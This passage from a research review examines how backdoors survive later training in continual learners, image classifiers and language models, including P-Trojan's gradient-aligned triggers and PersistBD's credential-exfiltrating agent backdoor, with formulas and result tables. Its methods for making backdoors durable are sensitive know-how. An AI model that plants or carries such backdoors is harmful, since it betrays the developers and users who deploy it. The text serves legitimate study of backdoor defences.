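Several of the high ASRs come from models too inaccurate to be useful. On permuted MNIST, generative replay left a clean accuracy of 26% on the smaller network and 35% on ResNet18. The generator failed to produce useful imitations of the old tasks, and accuracy was similarly low without the attack, at 22% and 37%. An ASR of 91% on such a model is weak evidence about whether a backdoor could survive in a working one.

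The same problem affects split CIFAR-10, where every task has two classes and guessing gives 50%. Generative replay on the smaller network had a clean accuracy of 52% and an ASR of 94%. A model that gave the attacker's label to every picture, with or without the patch, would score 50% on clean pictures and 100% on triggered ones, so this result could come from a model that has learned almost nothing about the trigger. ResNet18's clean accuracy was only slightly better, at 63%.

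Generative replay therefore gave a meaningful test only on split MNIST, so most of the evidence on replay comes from A-GEM, where ASRs ranged from 85% to 93%. Guo and colleagues do not say whether any images in A-GEM's buffer carried the patch. If some did, the later tasks would not count as clean updates.

### Why similar success rates do not rank the methods

The average ASR hardly differed between regularization and replay methods. On the smaller network it was 90.6% for regularization and 90.7% for replay, and on ResNet18 it was 90.8% and 89.4%. These similar averages do not necessarily mean that a backdoor survives equally well under both.

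However, the researchers used a larger share of the important neurons against the replay methods, because they had found that weights change more under replay. This adjustment may explain the similar ASRs. A controlled comparison would have used the same neurons in every case and changed only the owner's method.

Under EWC, the backdoor's average ASR over both networks and all three collections was about 90%, practically the same as under A-GEM, even though EWC protects the very weights that the attacker selects. Because of the adjustment, the experiment cannot show whether EWC's penalty adds little or made up for the smaller share of neurons. It does suggest that an attacker who knows which family of methods the owner will use can adapt to it.

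Guo and colleagues also tested two existing defences, SentiNet and I-BAU, against the latent attack under LwF. After they adapted the attack to each defence, the ASR fell only from 90% to 89.5% with SentiNet and to 88% with I-BAU.

### Beyond task-incremental learning

All these experiments used the task-incremental setting, which suits this attack because the patch never competes with classes the model learned later.

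For their *BadGCL* experiments, Li and colleagues adapted the Latent Task Backdoor to graphs and ran it over much longer sequences than the original ones. They measured the ASR after the last task on inputs from the poisoned first task, which avoids both the averaging and the doubt about which inputs count. In the task-incremental setting, the ASR fell from about 100% to between 77% and 85%, while none of the ordinary graph backdoors ended above 69%. This supports the main claim of Guo and colleagues. However, the attack did more damage to the graph models. On one citation network with a replay method, it reduced clean accuracy from 93% to 82%.

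In the class-incremental setting, the final ASR was only 3% to 6%, no better than for the ordinary backdoors. Some of this failure comes from general forgetting, since clean accuracy on the same citation network also fell, from 78% to 39%. These figures come from a paper that proposes a rival attack, and its version of the Latent Task Backdoor may not have been tuned as carefully as the original.

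General forgetting cannot explain every class-incremental failure. On split CIFAR-10, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, measured an ASR of only 9% to 25% for this attack under five replay methods, even though clean accuracy was 85% or more. Each result came from a single run. One likely reason for the low ASR is that their networks had a frozen pretrained base, which left the attack fewer neurons to use. Another is that the neurons important to the first task do not stay stable in class-incremental learning, so the attacker has no basis for predicting which neurons will change least.

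## Triggers optimised against simulated future updates

An attacker who cannot tell which neurons will stay stable can rehearse the owner's later training instead. The attacker trains a private copy of the model on data that stand in for the owner's, checks whether the backdoor still works, and adjusts it until it does. Suppose the copy goes through $K$ simulated updates and has weights $\theta_k$ after update $k$. The attacker then looks for a trigger $\delta$ that minimises

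$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} L\big(f_{\theta_k}(x+\delta),\, y^+\big)$$

averaged over many pictures $x$, where $y^+$ is the attacker's label. An attacker who also controls the training can leave the trigger alone and adjust the model's weights.

Researchers have tried both approaches on image classifiers, and have also simulated updates to a multimodal model. Optimising the trigger makes persistence harder to measure, because the formula does not require the copies to contain a backdoor. The optimised trigger may be a pattern that fools classifiers of this kind, including unpoisoned ones, in which case a high ASR would not be evidence that the model has retained a backdoor.

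### Moving the backdoor to a flat region

*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that adjusts the model's weights and uses standard triggers. The attacker trains the whole model and gives it to a victim, who fine-tunes it on a small set of clean images. The attack treats this fine-tuning as the second task in continual learning, and the attacker simulates it in advance.

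The attacker first trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, which gives a model with weights $\theta_{B_0}$. Training then continues on clean images $D_1$ alone, with the loss

$$L(D_1;\theta) + R(\theta_{B_0}, \theta)$$

The term $R$ stands for a continual-learning method, such as the EWC penalty, that keeps the model close to $\theta_{B_0}$. Here the attacker, not the owner, uses the method to limit forgetting.

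During the initial training, the attacker also looks for a flat minimum, a set of weights around which the loss stays low. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance $r$ in a direction with curvature $h$ raises the loss by about $hr^2/2$. A move of 0.5 adds 5 to the loss if the curvature is 40, but only 0.05 if it is 0.4. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing training method, finds flat minima by minimising the highest loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

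$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Since the loss includes the poisoned images, the backdoor should tolerate small changes to the weights too. The Neurotoxin experiments had already linked lower curvature with longer backdoor lifespans in federated learning. Flatness also makes the weights move less. Pham and colleagues found that their models had much smaller gradients early in fine-tuning than ordinary backdoored models did.

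To find out where fine-tuning takes a model, they mixed the weights of the backdoored model $\theta_B$ and the fine-tuned model $\theta_F$ in varying proportions:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_B + t\,\theta_F$$

They then measured loss and accuracy as $t$ went from 0 to 1. With an ordinary BadNets backdoor, clean accuracy stayed level along the whole line, while the ASR fell to nearly zero. Models with and without the backdoor therefore fit the clean data about equally well, which the convex theory of Li, Bhagoji and colleagues rules out. With the new attack, the ASR stayed high along the whole line. Fine-tuning had not moved the model out of the backdoored region, but the test does not show how hard that region is to leave, because the gradients were small and the two ends of the line may therefore have been close together.

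The table gives the ASR, in per cent, for ResNet18 before and after three kinds of fine-tuning. NAD uses a separately fine-tuned copy of the model as a guide, and FT-SAM combines fine-tuning with SAM. The two-step attack used EWC in its second step. ImageNet-10 has ten classes of larger photographs.

| Data | Trigger | Attacker's training | Before | Standard | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
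| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | Ordinary | 99.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | Two-step | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | Ordinary | 100 | 8.5 | 22.3 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | Two-step | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet-10 | BadNets | Ordinary | 99.4 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| ImageNet-10 | BadNets | Two-step | 100 | 76.5 | 74.0 | 86.3 |
| ImageNet-10 | Blend | Ordinary | 99.7 | 6.9 | 12.7 | 1.4 |
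| ImageNet-10 | Blend | Two-step | 97.4 | 74.1 | 73.4 | 46.8 |

The attack worked almost perfectly on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but clearly less well on the larger photographs. The comparison on ImageNet-10 is also uneven because, with the BadNets trigger, standard fine-tuning cut the ordinary model's clean accuracy from 90% to 51%, but the two-step model's only from 89% to 85%. Part of the gap in ASR therefore probably reflects general damage to the ordinary model.

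These tests of persistence are also fairly mild. The victim fine-tunes once, on data from the original distribution, and adds no classes. The highest learning rate for standard fine-tuning was 0.01, while the schedule Li, Bhagoji and colleagues used to remove backdoors peaked at 0.5. Larger steps might move the model out of even a flat region.

### What EWC added to the attack

Pham and colleagues tested parts of their method separately on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets trigger. Without SAM, the ASR after standard fine-tuning was 2% for ordinary backdoor training and 23% with a plain second step on clean images (rehearsal alone). Adding a method against forgetting to that step raised the ASR to 41% with EWC and 51% with A-GEM. After FT-SAM, none of these versions had an ASR above 14%. With SAM but no second step, the ASR after standard fine-tuning was 3%.

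When the attacker used SAM, adding EWC made no visible difference on CIFAR-10, because the second step already gave a 100% ASR without it. On ImageNet-10, EWC raised the ASR after standard fine-tuning by 6 to 16 percentage points, depending on the trigger.

EWC mattered most when the attacker's second step used a high learning rate. At that rate, training on clean images without EWC removed the backdoor before the victim received the model, leaving an ASR of 7%. With EWC, the ASR was 82% before the victim's fine-tuning and 80% after it. Clean accuracy at the end of the second step was 85% with EWC and 90% without it.

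This comparison changes only the use of EWC, so it is good evidence that EWC can protect a backdoor from clean updates that would otherwise be large enough to erase it. The comparison covers one network, one trigger and one dataset, and EWC lowered clean accuracy by about four points.

### Attacking a learner whose main network stays frozen

*Attack On Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2024) studies an attacker with much less control. The attack targets prompt-based continual learners, which start from a large pretrained image network and never change its weights. Instead, they train small sets of numbers called prompts, which enter the network alongside the image and adapt the network to new classes.

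In L2P, the earliest of these learners, each prompt in a shared pool has a key. The frozen network turns an image into a query vector, and the learner selects the prompts whose keys have the highest cosine similarity to that vector. Training adjusts the prompts, the keys and the output layer. The learner stores no old images, which suits owners who collect data from several suppliers and may not keep the images.

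The attacker supplies the images for one class, the target class, and wants the model to assign that label to every image with the trigger. The attacker cannot change labels, does not know which learner the owner uses, and sees none of the other suppliers' data. The trigger is a faint pattern added to at most 25 images, or about 0.1% of the training data in the main experiments. At test time, the attacker makes the pattern three times as strong.

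The attacker doesn't have the other suppliers' images, so has to simulate future updates using a public dataset. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this works because prompts map the frozen network's existing features to the owner's labels. A trigger that changes which prompts the learner selects should therefore work on unfamiliar images too. They found that triggered images were most similar to a prompt that clean images matched least. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the ASR was at least 99.9% whether the attacker had used TinyImageNet or CIFAR-100 for the simulation.

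The evidence for transfer between learners is slightly weaker than for transfer between datasets. The attacker's practice model is a version of L2P, and L2P and its close variant were among the easiest to attack. The ASR was somewhat lower on HiDe-Prompt, which uses a differently pretrained network.

### Static and dynamic rehearsal

The attacker splits the public collection in two. In the static stage, the practice learner trains on one half together with the attacker's own images, and its prompts $P$ then stay fixed while the attacker optimises the trigger:

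$$\min_\delta \sum_{x \in D_m} L\big(\phi(f(x+\delta; P)),\, c_m\big)$$

Here $D_m$ is the attacker's set of images, $c_m$ is their class, $f$ is the frozen network and $\phi$ is the output layer. The images already belong to the target class, so the optimisation finds a pattern that makes them look more typical of that class. *Narcissus* (2022) had earlier given the same description of triggers optimised on a fixed practice model.

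The dynamic stage adds simulated later updates. The practice learner trains on the other half of the public data. The attacker then alternates between improving the trigger and training the prompts a little further, so each new version of the trigger has to work on a learner that has changed since the previous version.

The main tests used ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes, divided into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. The attacker's class was in the first task, so 4, 9 or 19 clean tasks followed. The table gives the ASR in per cent, measured on images from all the tasks.

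| Learner | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| L2P-PGP | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| DualPrompt | 99.6 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| DualPrompt-PGP | 99.8 | 99.2 | 97.0 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7 | 94.7 | 93.8 |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2 | 96.6 | 71.3 |

Clean accuracy changed by at most about one point. CODA-Prompt combines all its prompts in a weighted sum instead of selecting a few, so clean prompts still influence how the learner classifies a triggered image. Nguyen and colleagues think this explains its lower attack success rate.

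They also moved the attacker's class to the last of ten tasks, where no clean training follows. The ASR on L2P was then 99.9%, compared with 99.6% when the class was in the first task, so nine clean tasks lowered it by only about 0.3 percentage points. In *BadGCL*'s comparison, by contrast, graph backdoors had mostly disappeared in the class-incremental setting. A likely reason for the persistence on L2P is that the network is frozen, so most of the computation that responds to the trigger is the same after the last task as after the first.

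The dynamic stage's contribution is harder to determine. On the bird dataset, the *Narcissus* trigger worked well at first but ended with an ASR between 10% and 58%, depending on the learner and the practice data. However, the new attack also used a different loss, and adding more rounds of rehearsal did not consistently raise the ASR.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 5% of the clean data left the ASR on L2P at 97% or higher. A stronger defence that resets the output layer and pushes it away from its old weights cut the ASR to zero, but clean accuracy fell from about 62% to 57% at best. This defence also needs stored images from every task, and these learners are designed to avoid storing them.

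### Anchoring the trigger in early layers

Most continual learners change their main network. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (2026) reports that the neurons most important to a task do not stay stable in class-incremental learning. Guo and colleagues' task-incremental attack relied on that stability.

According to the paper's abstract, knowledge of old tasks persists in certain subspaces of the shallow layers, the ones nearest the input. In the attack, called PBTO, the attacker trains a practice model on a series of stand-in tasks and saves its weights along the way. The attacker then optimises one trigger that produces the target label on all the saved versions, and ties the internal response it causes to the shallow layers. The attacker plants the trigger by altering a small number of early training examples.

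This seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that early layers usually changed more than later ones. Both could be true, because a layer's weights can change considerably while some combinations of its outputs stay nearly the same. The earlier measurements also came from a small network in the task-incremental setting.

The abstract reports a high final ASR on every benchmark but gives no figures. It also calls PBTO the first persistent and targeted backdoor attack in class-incremental learning, which is hard to reconcile with the results on prompt-based learners unless the claim excludes models with a frozen base.

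### Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned model

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, calculated to make a model give a wrong answer. It exploits weaknesses that normal training leaves, so the attacker does not have to tamper with training. A universal perturbation is one pattern that works on many images, and in use it looks just like a backdoor trigger.

Some attacks combine a perturbation trigger with data poisoning. *Silent Killer* (2023) builds on earlier work that used a universal perturbation as a trigger. On MNIST, a version without false labels had an attack success rate of 79%. Preparing the poison so that its effect on training matched the attacker's goal raised this to 97%, which suggests that both the perturbation and the poisoning contributed.

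The difference matters for persistence because a perturbation that fools a clean model does not depend on anything the attacker planted. Removing the poisoned images and retraining would not stop it, and its survival through ten updates would not show that a continual-learning method had preserved a backdoor.

To separate the two, a researcher can train a control model with the same learner and sequence of tasks but without poison, then apply the same trigger. If the ASR is 98% on the poisoned model and 1% on the control, the poisoning accounts for nearly all the effect. If the control's ASR is 95% instead, the poisoning accounts for about three points. The researcher should test the control after the last task as well as the first, since a clean model's weaknesses also change as it learns.

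Nguyen and colleagues ran this test on two versions of their trigger, one using cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and the other using binary cross-entropy. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each version produced the target label on learners trained without poison.

| Clean learner | Tasks | Cross-entropy trigger | Binary cross-entropy trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 5 | 34 | 0 |
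| L2P | 10 | 74 | 0 |
| DualPrompt | 10 | 43 | 0 |
| DualPrompt | 20 | 97 | 0 |

The cross-entropy trigger had an ASR of 97% on the clean DualPrompt learner with 20 tasks, which has no backdoor. This is almost the same as the 96% that the finished attack, with the binary version, had on the poisoned learner.

The binary version also passed a stricter test. The clean learner ranked the target class among its five most likely answers for at most 2.7% of triggered images, about the rate expected by chance with 200 classes. In a related experiment on L2P with ten tasks, the ASR was 0% with no poisoned images, 92% with five and 99.6% with 25. The learner clearly acquired this response from the poisoned images, so the persistence figures for this attack describe a backdoor.

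### Why a different loss might help

Nguyen and colleagues want triggers to have "authenticity", meaning that they work only because of the poisoning. They criticise ordinary cross-entropy for making the target class compete with the others. Its gradient with respect to the target's score $s_t$ is $p_t - 1$, where $p_t$ is the target's softmax probability. Binary cross-entropy converts each score separately with the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which gives a gradient of $\sigma(s_t) - 1$.

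Suppose a triggered image has a score of 5 for the target class and 8 for one other class. With softmax, the target's probability is about 5% and the gradient on its score is −0.95, so training raises the score strongly until the target is well ahead. With the sigmoid, the target's probability is already 99.3% and the gradient is only −0.007, so the score hardly rises and the other class can still win on a clean model. Training on the poisoned data then teaches the learner itself to connect the pattern with the target.

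This explanation is incomplete, because binary cross-entropy also applies to the other class. That class's score of 8 has a gradient of almost 1, so the optimisation lowers the score strongly, which would also help the trigger fool a clean model. The measurements on clean learners support the remedy much better than the argument does. The researchers concede that some competition between classes remains necessary, and their procedure uses ordinary cross-entropy for the first version of the trigger.

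### Adversarial perturbations under later updates

If adversarial perturbations always stopped working after a few updates, an ASR that stayed high would be enough to identify a backdoor. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how long these perturbations last in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*. They divided CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet into ten tasks of ten classes each. Each attack targeted a class from the first task and did not involve poisoning the training data.

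Ordinary perturbations became less effective as the model was updated. MIFGSM, a well-known method that calculates the perturbation from the first model's gradients, had an average ASR of 22% across all ten successive models on CIFAR-100. This average includes the model the perturbation was designed for, so the ASR on later models was probably lower. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to shifts in how the network represents old classes as it learns new ones.

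They then designed a perturbation to keep working as the model is updated. It combines the gradients of the first model with guidance from the image-and-text model CLIP, so that the pattern resembles the target class in a general way. The attacker needs access to the first model and the names of all the classes the owner will add, but not the training data. The average ASR over the ten models rose to 50% on CIFAR-100 and 30% on the ImageNet classes. Without the first model, the average was 35% for the new method and about 7% for the older ones, some of which had hardly worked.

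Results differ widely between target classes, which the averages do not show. On CIFAR-100, across five continual-learning methods, the new perturbation averaged 87% when the target was "bicycle" and 18% when it was "cloud". For "bicycle" with the bias correction of Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, the average over all ten models was 99.98%. No images were poisoned, so even a very durable ASR does not prove that a model contains a backdoor. A control on one target class may also not be representative of others.

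These perturbations also lasted least when the owner used no protection against forgetting. On CIFAR-100, the new method averaged 9% under plain fine-tuning and 85% under PodNet, a method based on distillation. A learner that keeps its old representations will also keep their weaknesses, so the same pattern in a poisoned model would not by itself show that distillation protects backdoors. Only a comparison with clean models can separate the two effects.

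The same problem may affect the *Narcissus* result on prompt-based learners. Its trigger was optimised on a fixed surrogate model with ordinary cross-entropy, the loss that produced adversarial patterns in the other experiment. The attack success rate started high and fell quickly, which could mean that the learner forgot a backdoor, or that the trigger was an adversarial pattern that stopped working as the model changed.

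Liu and colleagues also included a binary cross-entropy term when they built their perturbation to fool clean models, so using that loss does not guarantee an authentic trigger. Each new attack needs its own control.

### Attacks without a reported control

Pham and colleagues report no test on unpoisoned models, but an adversarial explanation is unlikely because they chose their triggers in advance, such as a small square of random colours, and did not optimise them against any model. Their comparison with an ordinary BadNets model also serves as an indirect control. After fine-tuning, that model responded to the same square on only 1% to 3% of CIFAR-10 images in most tests, so the pattern has little effect once the backdoor has gone.

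In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested four standard attacks, including BadNets and Blend, on clean models. The attack success rate was close to chance, at about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. This control result is mostly what one would expect for simple fixed triggers.

It matters much more for PBTO, which optimises one pattern to fool every saved version of a practice model. A durable adversarial perturbation would be built the same way. The abstract mentions no test on an unpoisoned model, and without one it is unclear whether the high final ASR comes from a backdoor, an adversarial pattern or both.

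### Looking inside the model

Abad and colleagues propose checking how a trigger works as well as how often it succeeds. They measure how the original trigger shifts a poisoned model's internal features. If $\mu_{trig}$ is the average feature vector of triggered images and $\mu_{clean}$ that of the same images without the trigger, the backdoor direction is

$$d = \frac{\mu_{trig} - \mu_{clean}}{\|\mu_{trig} - \mu_{clean}\|}$$

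In a BadNets model trained on CIFAR-10, moving the features of clean images along this direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. A new pattern that causes a similar shift may work through the same backdoor.

They then searched for patterns that produce the target label and move the features along $d$. These patterns still worked after defences had apparently removed the backdoor. On models repaired with NAD, the original trigger had an ASR of 7% to 10%, while the new patterns had 63% to 85%. If these patterns do use the old backdoor, testing with the original trigger can make a backdoor seem to be gone when part of it remains.

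But the new patterns are optimised perturbations, and the reported clean-model baseline covers only the original triggers. Any pattern that moves an image towards the target class probably shifts the image's features partly along $d$, even in a model that was never poisoned. Running the same search on clean models would show how much of the 63% to 85% depends on the backdoor.

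## Language models fine-tuned on one task after another

An attacker who releases a backdoored language model to the public has little idea which tasks users will fine-tune it on. Cui and colleagues designed the P-Trojan attack for this case. The attacker picks a trigger that normal training on one known task should reinforce, instead of simulating the users' tasks.

### From film reviews to code and mathematics

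The attacker takes a public model and trains it on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled "positive" or "negative". In the poisoned samples, a few trigger tokens (words or pieces of words) follow the review, and the answer is "sorry, I cannot answer that". The poison ratio is 40%, far higher than in most of the image experiments.

After the release, users train the model twice on clean data. The cleanup round uses correctly labelled reviews from SST-2, the task that the attacker poisoned. Cui and colleagues consider this the worst case for the attacker. The cross-task round uses short programming problems (MBPP) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

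### Aligning two gradients

Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the weights, and $g_b$ the gradient of the backdoor loss $L_b$. A user's training step changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_c$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To first order, the backdoor loss then becomes

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and a step that lowers the clean loss also lowers the backdoor loss. Suppose the backdoor loss is 0.50, both gradients have length 2, and $\eta$ is 0.05. With a cosine similarity of 0.6, the dot product is 2.4 and the backdoor loss falls by 0.12, to 0.38. With a similarity of 0.2 it falls to 0.46, and with −0.2 it rises to 0.54.

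The attacker cannot choose the users' data but can choose the trigger $\tau$, which affects the backdoor's gradient. P-Trojan looks for the trigger with the highest similarity:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_\tau \frac{G_b(\tau)\cdot G_c}{\|G_b(\tau)\|\,\|G_c\|}$$

Unlike the gradients in the first formula, $G_b$ and $G_c$ are taken with respect to the last layer's embeddings, the vectors that represent each token just before the model computes its output. Cui and colleagues use them because handling a gradient over a billion weights takes a lot of computation, and because they consider similarity in so many dimensions uninformative. Once the attacker has found a trigger, ordinary fine-tuning on the poisoned reviews implants the backdoor.

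### Results on three small models

The comparison included an ordinary trigger made of rare tokens, a trigger optimised to make the model produce the attacker's answer, and the weight-editing attack BadEdit. The table gives the ASR in per cent. B stands for billion parameters.

| Model | Attack | At release | After cleanup | After cross-task round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Ordinary trigger | 100 | 70 | below 30 |
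| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Output-optimised trigger | 100 | 91 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | BadEdit | 69 | 48 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Ordinary trigger | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Output-optimised trigger | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | BadEdit | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Ordinary trigger | 46 | 0 | 0 |
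| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Output-optimised trigger | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | BadEdit | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the two larger models, fine-tuning on clean reviews almost completely removed the ordinary backdoor. On the 1.5B model, that backdoor worked less than half the time even before this training, so the output-optimised trigger is better evidence there. Clean training cut its ASR from 100% to 4%. P-Trojan's ASR fell by at most one percentage point on any model. It stayed at 100% when the attacker poisoned the mathematics task instead, and when users fine-tuned on a five-grade version of the reviews.

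P-Trojan may have made the model worse at mathematics. After the cross-task round, the 1.5B model with P-Trojan solved 41% of the problems, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor and 54% to 55% for models with the other attacks.

Cui and colleagues report the accuracy of unpoisoned models but not how these models respond to the optimised trigger. Their search optimises the trigger for similar gradients rather than for the attacker's answer, so it is less likely than the output-optimised search to find a pattern that fools an unpoisoned model. Ruling this out would still require testing the trigger on unpoisoned models.

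### What replay and freezing added

The cross-task results for the two larger models come from training with replay, in which the users mixed 2,000 clean SST-2 reviews into the code and mathematics data. On the 1.5B model, Cui and colleagues also ran the cross-task round without replay, and with part of the network frozen. The table gives P-Trojan's ASR and the accuracy on each task, in per cent.

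| Cross-task training | ASR | Reviews | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67 | 81 | 46 | 46 |
| All weights, with replay | 100 | 88 | 41 | 46 |
| Part of the network frozen | 100 | 95 | 58 | 10 |

Without replay, the backdoor failed on a third of triggered reviews after one round of unrelated training, an attack success rate (ASR) of 67%. The headline persistence of 100% therefore depends partly on how users train the model. All the ASRs are whole numbers, which would fit a test on 100 prompts. If so, the margin of error on the 67% is about ±9 points, too small to explain the gap between 67% and 100%.

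The replayed reviews carry no trigger, so they do not rehearse the backdoor as a buffer with poisoned samples would. Clean reviews had even removed the ordinary backdoor in the cleanup round. On the 1B model, the ASR of the output-optimised trigger fell from 77% to 29% even though the users replayed reviews. Clean replay thus does not protect every backdoor, but it seems to help one that is already closely tied to the replayed task.

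That fits gradient alignment, but a simpler possible explanation is that replay keeps the weights used for the review task from drifting, and the P-Trojan backdoor depends on many of the same weights. Replaying the same amount of unrelated text would help distinguish the two explanations.

The result with freezing is harder to interpret, because a backdoor is more likely to survive in a network that changes less. The model largely failed to learn one of the new tasks, solving only 10% of the programming problems, compared with 46% when all the weights could change.

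According to the caption of the main results, the cross-task round used replay, but the appendix mentions replay only for the two models with at least a billion parameters. If the 0.5B model was trained without replay, its 99% ASR would show that P-Trojan can survive unrelated training without it. In another test, users trained the 1.5B model on code and mathematics and then on reviews. The ASR was 99% after the first round and 98% after the second. Cui and colleagues do not say whether the first round included replay, but it probably did, because accuracy on reviews after that round was 90%, well above the 81% without replay in the main comparison.

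### Does gradient alignment explain the persistence?

Cui and colleagues conclude that the ordinary backdoor faded because its gradient conflicted with the clean one. They cite two measurements, apparently from the 0.5B model. The ordinary trigger had a gradient similarity of 0.20, and its ASR fell from 100% to 70% in the cleanup round. P-Trojan had a similarity of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%.

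But because 0.20 is positive, clean training should, by the first-order formula, have strengthened the ordinary backdoor too, only more slowly. The backdoor weakened instead, so something else must have been the cause.

One candidate is curvature, which the first-order formula leaves out. The next term in the expansion adds about $\eta^2 \|g_c\|^2 h/2$ to the backdoor loss, where $h$ is the curvature of that loss in the direction of the step. In the earlier example, a curvature of 16 adds 0.08. The ordinary backdoor's loss then rises from 0.50 to 0.54, while the aligned backdoor's loss still falls, to 0.46. Curvature may matter even more in practice, because a well-trained backdoor sits close to a minimum of its own loss, where $g_b$ is nearly zero and the first-order term almost vanishes whatever the angle. Pham and colleagues' success with flat minima in image classifiers also suggests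 that curvature matters.

Cui and colleagues' own theory includes a term of this kind. For an update $\delta$ of size at most $\Delta$, and a gradient similarity of $s$, they derive

$$L_b(\theta+\delta) \le L_b(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \upsilon\,\Delta\, G\, s$$

Here $\beta$ limits the curvature, $G$ limits the size of the gradients, and $\upsilon$ is a positive constant. They infer that the backdoor loss cannot rise with perfect alignment ($s=1$), but this follows only if $\Delta$ is smaller than $2\upsilon G/\beta$. For larger updates, the curvature term dominates and the bound allows the loss to rise.

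The other possible explanation is that the similarity was measured between gradients at the last layer's embeddings, whereas users change the weights. Two gradients can agree at the embeddings but not at the weights. In a model with two weights and a single number as its embedding, for example, raising that number might lower the clean and backdoor losses equally, giving the embedding gradients a similarity of 1. But if the embedding depends only on the first weight for clean prompts and only on the second for triggered prompts, the weight gradients are at right angles, and a training step on clean data has no effect on the backdoor. The proof rules out this case by assuming that the embeddings of clean and triggered prompts depend on the weights in exactly the same way. The trigger search also uses gradients from the model before poisoning, which may differ considerably from those that users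 encounter.

### Measuring alignment on the weights

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured alignment on the weights in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Their paper, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, examined software agents, which are language models that fix bugs by editing files and running commands. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the backdoored agent tried to send a file of credentials to the attacker.

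For ordinary backdoors, the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor's gradient was negative at all three sizes, between −0.08 and −0.14. Clean training therefore pushes against an ordinary backdoor when measured on the weights, as the first-order formula requires. The formula seems sound for small steps, and the positive 0.20 probably reflects the choice of embeddings, although the models and tasks also differ.

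Zhan and colleagues found that persistence depended on a backdoor's strength as well as on alignment. They defined strength as the negative logarithm of the backdoor's loss, and it can differ greatly between two backdoors that both have an ASR of 100%. Among variants of one model whose alignment was close to zero, the weakest backdoors had an ASR of 23% after clean training and the strongest up to 95%. P-Trojan's advantage over the ordinary trigger might therefore come partly from a stronger backdoor at release. Cui and colleagues do not report the backdoor loss, so their results cannot separate the effect of strength from that of alignment.

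To test the idea, Zhan and colleagues built PersistBD, an attack that keeps the trigger fixed and trains the backdoored model further before release to make the backdoor stronger and better aligned. The developers fine-tuned the agents on clean examples, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent when it succeeds at a task. The ordinary backdoor started with an ASR of 100% in every model. The table gives the percentage ASR after each stage.

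| Model | Backdoor | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Ordinary | 8 | 7 |
| 3B | PersistBD | 21 | 22 |
| 7B | Ordinary | 20 | 20 |
| 7B | PersistBD | 74 | 76 |
| 30B | Ordinary | 7 | 8 |
| 30B | PersistBD | 37 | 36 |

PersistBD raised both strength and alignment and improved survival in every model. The 30B model scored higher than the 7B model on both measures, but its backdoor survived only half as well, so measurements at release do not predict survival across models. Zhan and colleagues describe their formula as a local approximation, since both gradients change over thousands of updates.

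The 30B results also come from a badly damaged model. Implanting the backdoor cut the share of software problems the model solved from 34% to 7%, a drop that a developer would surely notice.

Reinforcement learning barely changed the attack success rate. This may be due more to the small size of the updates than to the method itself. Reinforcement learning ran for 150 steps, while fine-tuning ran for 3,000 at a peak learning rate a hundred times higher.

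Longer fine-tuning removed more of the ordinary backdoor, at least on new data. Another 3,100 updates on the same examples lowered the 7B model's ASR only from 20% to 17%. A further 3,100 updates on examples the model had never seen brought it down to 2%. The new examples were failed attempts at fixing bugs while the old ones were successful, so novelty may not be the only reason for the larger drop. The experiment still suggests that two short rounds, as in Cui and colleagues' main test, are weak evidence of how well a backdoor persists over a long series of updates.

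Zhan and colleagues also adapted P-Trojan to the 7B agent. Its ASR after fine-tuning was 52%, compared with 40% for an ordinary trigger and 80% for PersistBD. These figures come from an earlier division of the data, in which all the backdoors lasted longer. With 100 test cases, chance could account for part of the 12-point gap between P-Trojan and the ordinary trigger. The adaptation may not have been as well tuned as the original, but this is the only test of P-Trojan here on a model above 1.5 billion parameters, and persistence was far below 100%. Combining the optimised trigger with PersistBD reached 100%.

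### Poison in the pretraining data
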